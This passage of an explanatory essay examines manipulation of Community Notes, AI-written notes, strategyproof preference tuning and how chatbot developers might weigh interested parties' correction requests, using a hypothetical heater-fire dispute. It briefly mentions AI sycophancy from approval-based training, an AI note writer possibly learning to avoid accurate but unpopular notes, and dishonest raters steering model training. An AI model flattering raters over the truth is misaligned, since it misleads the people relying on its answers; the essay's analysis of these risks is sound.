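The notes that X does show are mostly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, summarises the outside research. One team judged 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. People also trust notes that explain what is wrong with a post more than they trust generic warning labels, though they may trust a note without changing their minds.

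The effect on a post's total engagement is much smaller, because notes arrive late. Notes published up to January 2025 took 26 hours to appear on average, and Laprevotte cites research showing that about 80% of a post's engagement had usually happened by then. Halving the remaining 20% would reduce the total by only about 10%. That fits another study Laprevotte cites, which found that introducing Community Notes did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

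Most notes never appear. In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues used, X was showing 7.9% of notes and had rated 4.0% unhelpful, while the other 88.1% needed more ratings. The share shown was about 11% for notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes about 6%. Many of the unseen notes should not be shown, but Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite a study of misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note. Users never saw the note in 74% of those cases.

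### It is easier to block a note than to promote one

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated raters, so they knew which notes were helpful. In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the software published all but 1.3% of the helpful ones. In larger simulations, where each rater saw only a fraction of the notes, as on X, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in most conditions, even though every rater was honest. Missing ratings probably explain much of the gap, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

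The researchers then added raters who marked down helpful notes from one side of the axis. When these made up about 20% of all raters, the software published none of that side's helpful notes and treated the other side's much as before. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could block nearly all of the targeted side's helpful notes.

Even 5% of the raters on X would be tens of thousands of people, but an interested party usually cares about a few notes and rarely wants to silence half the political spectrum. In Laprevotte's tests of X's present system, a single established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could get only 4.0% of their targets published. Blocking a note was easier than getting one published, which helps anyone who would rather have no correction, such as a company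 whose advertisement has attracted an accurate note.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if it has stronger support, on eight measures, than at least five notes X has already published. Adding this rule to the present system would have published 35,945 more notes over about ten months. X sometimes asks randomly chosen volunteers to rate a note, and they liked these extra notes about as much as the ones that only X's own system had published. The rule would also cut the share of notes that one account could block from 24.4% to 5.6%, but it would raise the share that five accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

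Selvam and colleagues studied a subtler threat, in which fake accounts rate notes in ways that make them look politically diverse, then all support the same note. The software would wrongly count this as agreement across the political divide. In their simulation, fewer than ten such ratings could push as many as 10.7% of below-median notes over the quality threshold. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, because it changes how much of the note's support the software attributes to politics.

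The 10.7% applies only to the core formula. X has other safeguards, including software to look for accounts that keep rating the same notes together. In response to the study, X began recalculating each score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't show the note. An organised group can't choose which of its members X will ask, so it would need far more accounts. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they have a stake in how secure it seems, but their jobs also let them put the defence into use before publishing.

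These attacks were simulated, but there have been real attempts too. Indicator investigated a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes and links to the investigation from its *AI Community Notes tracker*.

### When AI systems write the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, but people still do all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this division of labour and also proposed using the ratings to train the AI writers. According to Miller and colleagues, the number of notes shown each day has since risen by 86%. In June 2026, their AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but used only 22% of the ratings. It uses fewer ratings because it skips posts that are unlikely to get a note and deletes its notes when early ratings are poor.

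*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), an independent test, found less favourable results. X showed 13% of the AI writer's notes and 18% of human ones. But raters rejected only 1% of the AI notes, compared with 4% of the human ones. The AI writer started later on each post, so its notes collected fewer ratings, which counts against a note under X's formula.

Miller and colleagues measure success by whether raters approve of a note, not by whether it is true. They trained one of their models on what people had previously found helpful, the same kind of training that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Flattering both camps is harder than flattering one user, but a model could still learn to avoid accurate notes that one camp dislikes.

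DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, points out that X itself now runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Raters can reject anything these accounts propose, but they can only approve notes that someone has written. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note. It could also mean that volunteers stop writing notes when an AI usually writes one first.

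### Rules under which lying doesn't pay

Bridging is meant to discount partisan support after people have voted. Economists have also looked for *strategyproof* rules, under which nobody can get a better result by misreporting what they want.

The median is the standard example of a voting rule that gives a person no reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people say how many fires the chatbot should attribute to the heaters, and they answer 0, 4, 6, 9 and 11. The average and the median are both 6. If the person who wants 4 says 0 instead, the average falls to 5.2, closer to what they want, but the median stays at 6. They could move the median only by naming a number above 6, which would push it further from 4.

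Taking the median works if everyone has one favourite number and prefers results closer to it. Without that restriction, the median is among the most manipulable rules of its kind, according to *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026). However, with an odd number of voters *n*, nobody can manipulate it safely without knowing at least (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 of the other votes, or 51 in a group of 101. People may also want something other than a good result. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes raters who each want the system to adopt their own rating. Under a median rule, they all move towards the same answer, whatever they really think.

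Extra accounts can shift the median too. Four new ones that all submit 0 would lower it from 6 to 0. The original 6 was no better supported, since neither the investigators nor the campaigners had counted six fires.

Most disputes involve more than a single number. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies preference tuning with raters who want different things. In the recently proposed methods it examines, a developer estimates what each rater values and trains the model to do well by all of them. One of its examples fits the dispute over the heaters. One rater cares only about the company's case and the other only about the campaigners'. A balanced answer gives half of each side's case. A one-sided answer gives three-quarters of the company's case and none of the campaigners'.

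| What the raters report | Balanced answer | One-sided answer | Model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | ½ + ½ = 1 | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | Balanced answer |
| The company's rater pretends to dislike the campaigners' case | 0 + ½ = ½ | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | One-sided answer |

The lie raises the company's real benefit from ½ to ¾ and reduces the campaigners' from ½ to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with one existing training method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

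Their main result is that, with *k* raters, any fully strategyproof method can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/*k* of the benefit of the best possible model. With ten raters that is a tenth, and collecting more ratings doesn't help. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a voting rule which is strategyproof whatever people's preferences are must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two options fixed in advance. The first kind of rule ignores everybody else, and the second fails when both options are bad. Choosing the voter at random is fairer, but it still lets one person decide.

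Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for limiting how much a rater can gain by lying. Their method estimates each rater's values separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible estimate. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons that rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The price is accuracy. The method's possible shortfall from the best model has two parts, which grow roughly in line with:

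> √(*d* ÷ *k*) and *k* × √(*d* ÷ *n*)

Here *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater. Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. A chatbot's users typically rate a few answers each, on different subjects. The guarantee also assumes that the model can vary every feature independently, but in a short answer, saying more about the company's tests leaves less room for the campaigners' count.

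A more basic problem with applying any of this to facts is that a strategyproof rule gets people to report honestly what they want. The heater company really does want the chatbot to say "no established safety problem", and an honest report of that preference gives the developer no evidence about the fires.

### The limits of agreement

Bridging has a similar weakness, because it measures whether different people approve of a statement. If investigators later proved that the heaters had caused all eleven fires, note B would be true, but its quality would stay at 0.20 as long as the camp that sides with companies kept rejecting it. DiResta ran into this problem while building an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterms. She has supported Community Notes since 2022, but she warns that "consensus has its limits", and she describes the belief that elections are rigged as "MAGA catechism". People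 who hold that belief are most likely to vote down the notes that would be most useful to them.

When X's raters can't agree on a note, X shows the post without one. But a chatbot asked about the heaters has to give some answer, even if it only describes the disagreement.

False claims can also win support from both camps. Raters who had learned at school that the Haymarket prosecutors offered no evidence against the defendants would probably have approved that claim whatever their politics. Truong and colleagues explain that X's Community Notes software ignores raters whose judgments match its final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. This removes careless and hostile raters, but it could also remove an expert on a subject that most people get wrong. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving better raters more weight,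 which would help only if the system could identify them by something other than their agreement with other raters.

Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, which is a looser standard than correctness. Mantzarlis (2026) makes that point in the headline of his review of how Meta's version performed in the midterms, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*.

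Many disputes about companies divide a company from its critics, and a single political axis can't detect that division. The heater company's 30 employees presumably include both liberals and conservatives. If they all approved a note that favoured the company, the software would register agreement among people who usually disagree, without any of them having to disguise anything. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses a single axis "to avoid overfitting", or mistaking chance patterns for real divisions, and expects to add more as its data grow. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra axes might pick up differences in tone or humour instead of viewpoint.

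## How should a developer weigh a correction from someone with a stake?

Ratings and votes show which answer people prefer. A developer deciding whether a chatbot should blame the gas heaters for four fires or eleven also has to weigh the evidence that comes with a correction and judge how much the sender's stake should count against it.

### What a complaint is worth

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about the safety of companies' products, and 5% of them are wrong. The companies complain about 90% of the wrong answers, and also about 60% of the correct ones because an accurate answer can still hurt sales. The developer receives 450 justified complaints and 5,700 unjustified ones, so a complaint raises the probability that an answer is wrong from 5% to only about 7%.

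Readers with no stake seldom write in. Suppose one such reader sees each of 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and these readers complain about 10% of the wrong answers and 0.5% of the correct ones. They would make 50 justified complaints and about 48 unjustified ones, so a complaint raises the chance of an error to 51%. Their complaints are stronger evidence of an error than the company's because they rarely complain about correct answers, even if they know less than the company and are no more honest.

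The company can make up the difference with evidence. Suppose it attaches a document, such as an investigator's report, of a kind that exists for 80% of wrong answers and 4% of correct ones. Now 360 justified complaints and 228 unjustified ones come with a document, and the chance of an error is 61%. The general rule is:

> odds of an error afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the answer is wrong ÷ chance of it if the answer is right)

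The odds of an error start at 1 to 19. The company's complaint multiplies them by only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), while the document multiplies them by 20 (80 ÷ 4). The company's stake makes its complaint very weak evidence, but it doesn't weaken the document unless the company could have obtained it even if the answer were correct. If the company could pay a consultant for a favourable report on 40% of the correct answers, the report would only double the odds, and the chance of an error would be 14%.

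A missing document can also be informative. When the company complains without one, the chance of an error falls to under 2%, because a company with a good case would probably have sent its proof. Milgrom and Roberts described this sceptical reasoning. It would be unfair to apply it to someone whom a chatbot wrongly calls a fraudster. If a document exists for only 10% of people accused of fraud when the answer is wrong and for 0.5% when it is right, having one still multiplies the odds of an error by 20, but not having one leaves the chance of an error at about 7%.

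These results depend heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. If it were wrong nearly 36% of the time, the rate Bloomberg Government reported for answers about elections, the chance of an error given only the company's complaint would be 46%. A developer can estimate its own rates by investigating a random sample of complaints, including ones it would normally dismiss.

### When to change the answer

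The decision also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *C* be the cost of wrongly changing a correct answer, *E* the cost of wrongly refusing to fix an incorrect one, and *p* the chance of an error. Changing the answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *E*. Changing is therefore cheaper than refusing when:

> *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *E*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the company's 61% is enough. But wrongly removing a safety warning might lead to a house fire, while wrongly keeping one loses the company sales. If the developer considers a wrong change three times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold rises to 75%, and 61% is not enough.

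Wrongly leaving up an accusation of murder does more harm than wrongly taking it down. If it does 19 times as much harm, the threshold for removal is a 5% chance that the accusation is false, and even a complaint without evidence is enough. Wikipedia's exception for people who find serious errors about themselves has the same rationale.

A developer can also report the dispute, as a Wikipedia editor would by attributing each figure to its source. This has a cost as well, because readers get a less definite answer and a weak claim may look stronger than it is. Suppose a wrong refusal costs 1 and reporting the dispute costs 0.4 whichever side is right. At a 61% chance of error, the expected costs are:

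| Option | A wrong change costs 1 | A wrong change costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the answer | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| Report the dispute | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Refuse | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Changing the answer is narrowly the best option when the two possible errors are equally bad, and reporting the dispute is clearly best when one is three times as bad as the other. A complaint without evidence justifies neither. If it has a 7% chance of being correct, refusing has an expected loss of only 0.07, so the company can't turn an established fact into a "disputed" one just by objecting.

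### A procedure for the company's letter

The calculation is only as good as the developer's information about who is complaining and what the evidence is worth. Wikipedia's practices suggest a procedure for getting that information and keeping the decision open to challenge:

| Step | What the developer does | Wikipedia practice it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Asks who is behind the request and what they stand to gain | Paid editors name their employer and client |
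| Independent review | Gives the case to someone with no stake in it | Uninvolved volunteers answer edit requests and close discussions |
| Source check | Reads the documents supplied and looks for others | Editors verify claims and search for independent sources |
| Decision | Changes the answer, attributes the claims or refuses | Editors state uncontested facts plainly and attribute disputed ones |
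| Public log | Publishes the request, the evidence and the reasons | Article histories and talk pages |
| Appeal | Lets either side ask a different reviewer to look again | Editors can ask for a review of a closed discussion |
| Dated review | Sets a date for checking the decision again | Some restrictions and title freezes have an end or review date |

Disclosure has a mixed record on Wikipedia. It brought Joe DeSantis bad publicity, and the group behind 381 promotional accounts didn't disclose anything. A developer could easily reward concealment too. In the example above, the developer puts the chance of an error at 61% when the heater company sends its document openly. If an employee sent the same document while posing as a reader with no stake, the developer would put the chance at 95%. It can remove this incentive by treating every sender as an interested party until it has checked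 whether they have a stake. Some honest readers' complaints would then count for too little, but the developer could also ask randomly chosen users, as X does to protect Community Notes.

Wikipedia struggles to find enough independent reviewers. A developer can pay reviewers, but they should not come from its sales, public relations or government relations teams. It also matters who appoints them. The group that ran Croatian Wikipedia filled important posts with its friends. Assigning cases at random stops a company from cultivating one friendly reviewer, but the company can still keep rewording a failed request, as on Grokipedia. If each of twenty versions has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The developer should therefore treat all requests about the same claim as a single case.

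When checking sources, the reviewer has to ask how likely it is that each document would exist if the chatbot's answer were right. Copies of the same story count as one piece of evidence. Mistaking a second copy of an agency story for independent evidence, and multiplying the odds by 20 again, would raise the company's 61% to 97%. The dispute over the Holocaust in Poland shows that the reviewer also has to be able to read the sources, which may mean hiring a specialist.

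A developer should depart from Wikipedia's practice on unpublished documents. Wikipedia's volunteers can't use a family's settlement letter, but a paid reviewer can contact the family and the lawyers to check it. The reviewer should also invite the campaigners to reply, because the company can mislead the reviewer without forging anything. It can send the four reports that exist and leave out why there are no findings on the other seven fires, which the campaigners have every reason to point out.

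The reviewer should decide the two requests in the company's letter separately. The investigators' reports justify attributing "four" to the investigators and "eleven" to the campaigners, but they don't support stating "no established safety problem" as a fact. An interested party could exploit this step by demanding far more than it expects to get, hoping the reviewer will compromise. A developer's reviewer shouldn't invent a compromise between a letter and the evidence, just as Wikipedia's editors are not supposed to invent one between sources.

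The developer then publishes the decision. An invented log entry might read:

> 12 March. The manufacturer asked us to change "eleven fires" to "four" and add the phrase "no established safety problem". It supplied four investigators' reports. A campaign group supplied a settlement letter showing that the manufacturer had bought back seven burnt heaters. We decided to attribute both figures and refuse the phrase. We will review this decision on 12 September, or at the next model release if that is earlier.

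Researchers and volunteers uncovered most of what they know about manipulation on Wikipedia through public records. But entries for accepted suggestions in Grokipedia's log later changed to "rejected", so outsiders need to be able to keep their own copies. The log should also cover general instructions and name the organisation that asked for each one.

Contested decisions often need a second look. Wikipedia's reviewers upheld fewer than half of the challenged closings on one list. But appeals favour whoever can keep making them. A developer could allow each side one appeal, then reopen the case only for new evidence. Timothy Messer-Kruse would have qualified for a reopening in 2011, because he had published a book since his first attempt.

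The developer should set a date to review each correction, because a new model may bring back an error that was fixed in the old one, or investigators may publish findings that make the correction outdated. At each review, the developer should ask the model the question in several forms, since a correction may hold for only some of them. An interested party could fill the web with favourable pages before the review, so the reviewer should check what has changed in the evidence and not just count sources again.

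### What developers publish now

OpenAI's Model Spec already contains some of the rules a reviewer would need. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to give significant views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Wikipedia's due weight rule is based only on prominence, so adding evidential support could have helped Messer-Kruse. This addition also leaves more to the model's judgment when most sources accept one view and the best evidence supports another.

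OpenAI also told its models not to change their stance just to agree with a user, and not to let the facts in an answer depend on how the user phrases the question. By default, instructions on a web page have no authority over the model, so the heater company can't make chatbots trust its page just by ordering them to. But the company can still publish a false claim, which the model has to evaluate.

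The same version ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. If the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, hedging is never the best choice, because a confident answer does better when the model is more than 50% sure and giving no answer does better when it is less sure. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, the ranking stays the same, but hedging is the best choice when the model is between 50% and 83% sure. A developer has to decide how much worse one mistake is than another, just as it does when it sets a threshold for corrections.

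In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters when a user asks, for example, why the heaters caused eleven fires. In October, OpenAI removed much of the Spec's guidance on style but kept objectivity as a strong default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

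The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October revision similar overall to the previous version. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Contested facts are often difficult cases. OpenAI has compared the Spec to a written constitution, and a constitution needs rulings on particular cases to settle its meaning. A public log of corrections could provide such rulings for disputed facts.

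Anthropic calls its constitution for Claude the "final authority" on its vision for the model, and wrote it mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action, and the constitution as more concerned with character. Outsiders can cite a specific rule when they complain, but good character may help more in a dispute that nobody anticipated.

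Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude told it to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terminology and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". A model passes if it can describe a view so well that people who hold it would accept the description as their own. A reviewer could apply this test to an answer about the heaters by asking the company and the campaigners whether it states their positions fairly. But both could say yes even if the answer gave the wrong number of fires.

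A published rule is only useful if the model follows it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models sometimes don't. *SpecEval* (2025) tests this by having one model judge whether another follows a developer's published rules. In its main analysis, the rules, the answering model and the judge all come from the same developer. Passing this test is a minimum standard because the two models may miss the same violations, so the audit also tries judges from other developers.

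These rules all concern how a model should answer, and the channels for correcting an answer are much narrower. OpenAI says anyone, with or without an account, can ask it to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers if they believe the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. A representative can apply for them but may have to prove their authority. ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues companies' policies, quotes a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that lets people request a correction instead of removal. ConductAtlas notes elsewhere that this right depends on the law and on what the models can technically do.

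OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder, says it balances such requests against public interests like access to information and does not guarantee removal. This balancing is necessary because a politician could use the form to hide an accurate but embarrassing fact. Removal can also conflict with OpenAI's own rules. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI described refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda", and a chatbot that will not mention someone can't explain their part in a public controversy.

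OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024. It completed 75,560 of them (nearly 99%) at least in part and denied the other 1,066. These figures cover corrections of any personal data, so they don't show how often OpenAI corrected a model's answers. They also don't show how many of the requests were justified.

This channel covers only personal information, so neither the heater company nor the campaigners can use it. Both can rate the answer or comment on the Model Spec, but a rating doesn't include documents and the Spec is about general behaviour. OpenAI has sought wider views on that behaviour, including through pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Such studies can improve a rule for handling conflicting sources, but they don't examine the seven missing investigations.

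### Cost, privacy and the developer's own interests

A rough estimate using OpenAI's figures suggests that a large developer could afford to review correction requests carefully. If it received 76,626 requests a year about contested facts and spent two hours on each, it would need about 96 full-time reviewers, assuming each works 1,600 hours a year. But companies can now use AI to write complaints at almost no cost, so the number of requests could grow far beyond what any team could handle.

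Most of those complaints would not need two hours. The developer could return company complaints that lack evidence, combine requests about the same claim, and use a model to search for sources before a person decides. It could rank the remaining cases by how many people see the answer and how much harm a mistake would do. Private individuals would rank near the bottom because few people ask about them, so serious accusations against individuals need their own queue and a time limit. The developer can stop the model from repeating the accusation while the person waits for a decision.

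Disclosure and public logs can also harm people. An employee who leaks the heater company's fault reports may lose their job if the log names them. The developer can name organisations but not individuals, though readers then have to trust the developer's description of the evidence. An outside auditor with access to the full entries could check a sample of them. This would protect the employee and still make it risky for the developer to pass off a favour to its owner as a routine correction.

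Manipulators can learn from the log which kinds of evidence persuade reviewers, just as paid editors can read Wikipedia's rules. But even if the developer keeps everything secret, a public relations firm that sends a hundred requests will learn this by trial and error, while someone who complains once will not. Openness also helps defenders, as it did when researchers found weaknesses in Community Notes and X added a defence. A developer can publish its decisions and reasons without revealing how it links fake accounts.

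The developer may have a stake too, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A customer, an investor or a government buyer may want the correction, or the disputed fact may concern the developer's own conduct. OpenAI's 2025 Spec forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company as a goal, and one of its examples shows a model writing a critique of OpenAI on request. But these rules don't bind the people who decide on corrections. OpenAI says that legal, communications and global affairs staff are among those who give input on the Spec itself. They know things that researchers may not, but part of their job is to protect the company.

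The model might provide a small check on an owner who orders a self-serving change. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec asks it to flag signs of compromised oversight and any decisions it disagrees with. But the owner also controls the model's training and could decide who sees its warnings.

Another developer's model could act as a second reviewer. Anthropic did something similar when it had GPT-5 repeat part of its even-handedness test on 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. A rival's model can therefore reveal a disagreement about the standard, though a person still has to decide which grader is right.

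When the developer has a stake, people outside the company should make the final decision. A panel could follow the same procedure, publish its reasons and have the power to overrule the developer's staff. Wikipedia's editors elect their Arbitration Committee, but a chatbot's users have no comparable community to elect a panel, and the heater company could register its employees to vote in an open election. If the developer appoints and pays the panel, the members may hesitate to rule against it often. A regulator could appoint them instead, but governments have a stake in many of the most important disputes.
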